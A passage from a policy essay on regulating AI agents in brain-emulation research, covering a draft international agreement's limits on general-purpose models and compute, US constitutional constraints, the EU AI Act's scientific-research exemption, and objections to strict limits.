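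The draft would let people keep running existing general-purpose models, so a laboratory could keep its current agents but would not get more capable ones. That permission may not last. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. They think that if models can do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. Companies have released much more capable models since then, so an agreement signed now might have to be stricter about agents.

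The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, while encouraging work on specific applications, including scientific discovery. A laboratory would be allowed to use an agent to analyse fish recordings, but might not be allowed to give the supplier feedback that helped it train a better general-purpose model.

The limits could also apply to emulation research itself. In their notes, Scher and colleagues name connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, among the fields that the coalition might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Their definition of AI covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. They acknowledge that it may be too broad, but a working human emulation would clearly fit. A laboratory that used only narrow tools could therefore face restrictions because of what it was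 building, while a drug company using a general-purpose agent might not.

Governments would have trouble enforcing such limits inside a laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect computing centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 to be possibly quite difficult. Their draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A neuroscience group could run a downloaded agent on less than that, and measuring how much computation the agent used would not show whether it was deciding what counts as a neural response. Governments can therefore control the supply of general-purpose models much better than they can control how scientists use them.

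US law could narrow the options further. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, concludes that the Constitution significantly constrains the government's ability to govern AI. He examines how sources of law, including the First Amendment and administrative law, limit licensing models and classifying research. He presents the analysis as a starting point, and no court has yet considered a law like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

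### The EU's exemption for scientific research

The EU AI Act is already in place as a general law on AI, but it exempts some of the systems an emulation laboratory would use. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption is meant to respect the freedom of science (Recital 25).

A segmentation network that a laboratory trains and uses only to map brains should qualify for the exemption, but a commercial language model should not, because its developer built it for many purposes. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, also reads the exemption narrowly, as covering only models and systems that a provider specifically develops and deploys for research.

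It is less clear whether the research exemptions cover an agent that a laboratory makes by building its own neuroscience harness around a commercial model. The harness has a purely scientific purpose, but the model does not. The laboratory could argue that its system is exempt even though the supplier's model remains subject to the law. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on how the exemptions work in practice.

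The exemption doesn't keep tools narrow, because it depends on a system's purpose, not its autonomy. An AI scientist that chose every experiment itself could be exempt if its developers had built it only for research, even though a chatbot that only answered questions would not be.

A system can also lose the exemption when its use changes. If a laboratory builds a model of part of a patient's brain for a study, and a hospital then uses it to choose that patient's treatment, research is no longer the model's sole purpose. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the boundary between laboratory research and real-world use is blurred, and gives hypothetical ways to exploit this, such as adding live data to a simulated environment or splitting a model across several systems.

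### The case against strict limits

One objection to such limits is that emulation research is too small to affect AI risk. This is a convincing argument against a law aimed at emulation laboratories, since AI companies would carry on much as before without them. But it doesn't apply to hidden tests or frozen software, which a laboratory has reason to want even if it has no interest in AI risk, because they protect the evidence that a brain model is accurate.

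Another objection is that limits delay medical benefits. If a brain model led to a treatment that saved 10,000 lives a year, a nine-month delay would lead to 7,500 deaths. Aguirre accepts that doing without AGI would slow medicine down and calls this "a real cost". He replies that humanity can still build AGI later, once it can do so safely, whereas a disaster might be irreversible. That is a reasonable argument about AGI, but building it later would not help patients who die in the meantime. For emulation, the size of the loss is very uncertain, because no brain model has yet led to a treatment and an unchecked model could mislead doctors. The objection is stronger against a general ban on agents, which could slow many kinds of medical research.

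Strict limits may also reward whoever ignores them. Careful laboratories that publish later may win fewer grants and lose staff to less careful ones, leaving fewer people in the field who follow the rules. Funders could reduce this effect by paying for outside tests and giving credit for passing them. Journals could refuse to call a model an emulation without such tests. Neither measure would bind a company with private investors. It could still announce an emulation on its own website, as Eon did, and leave other scientists to check the claim with whatever code and data it chose to release.
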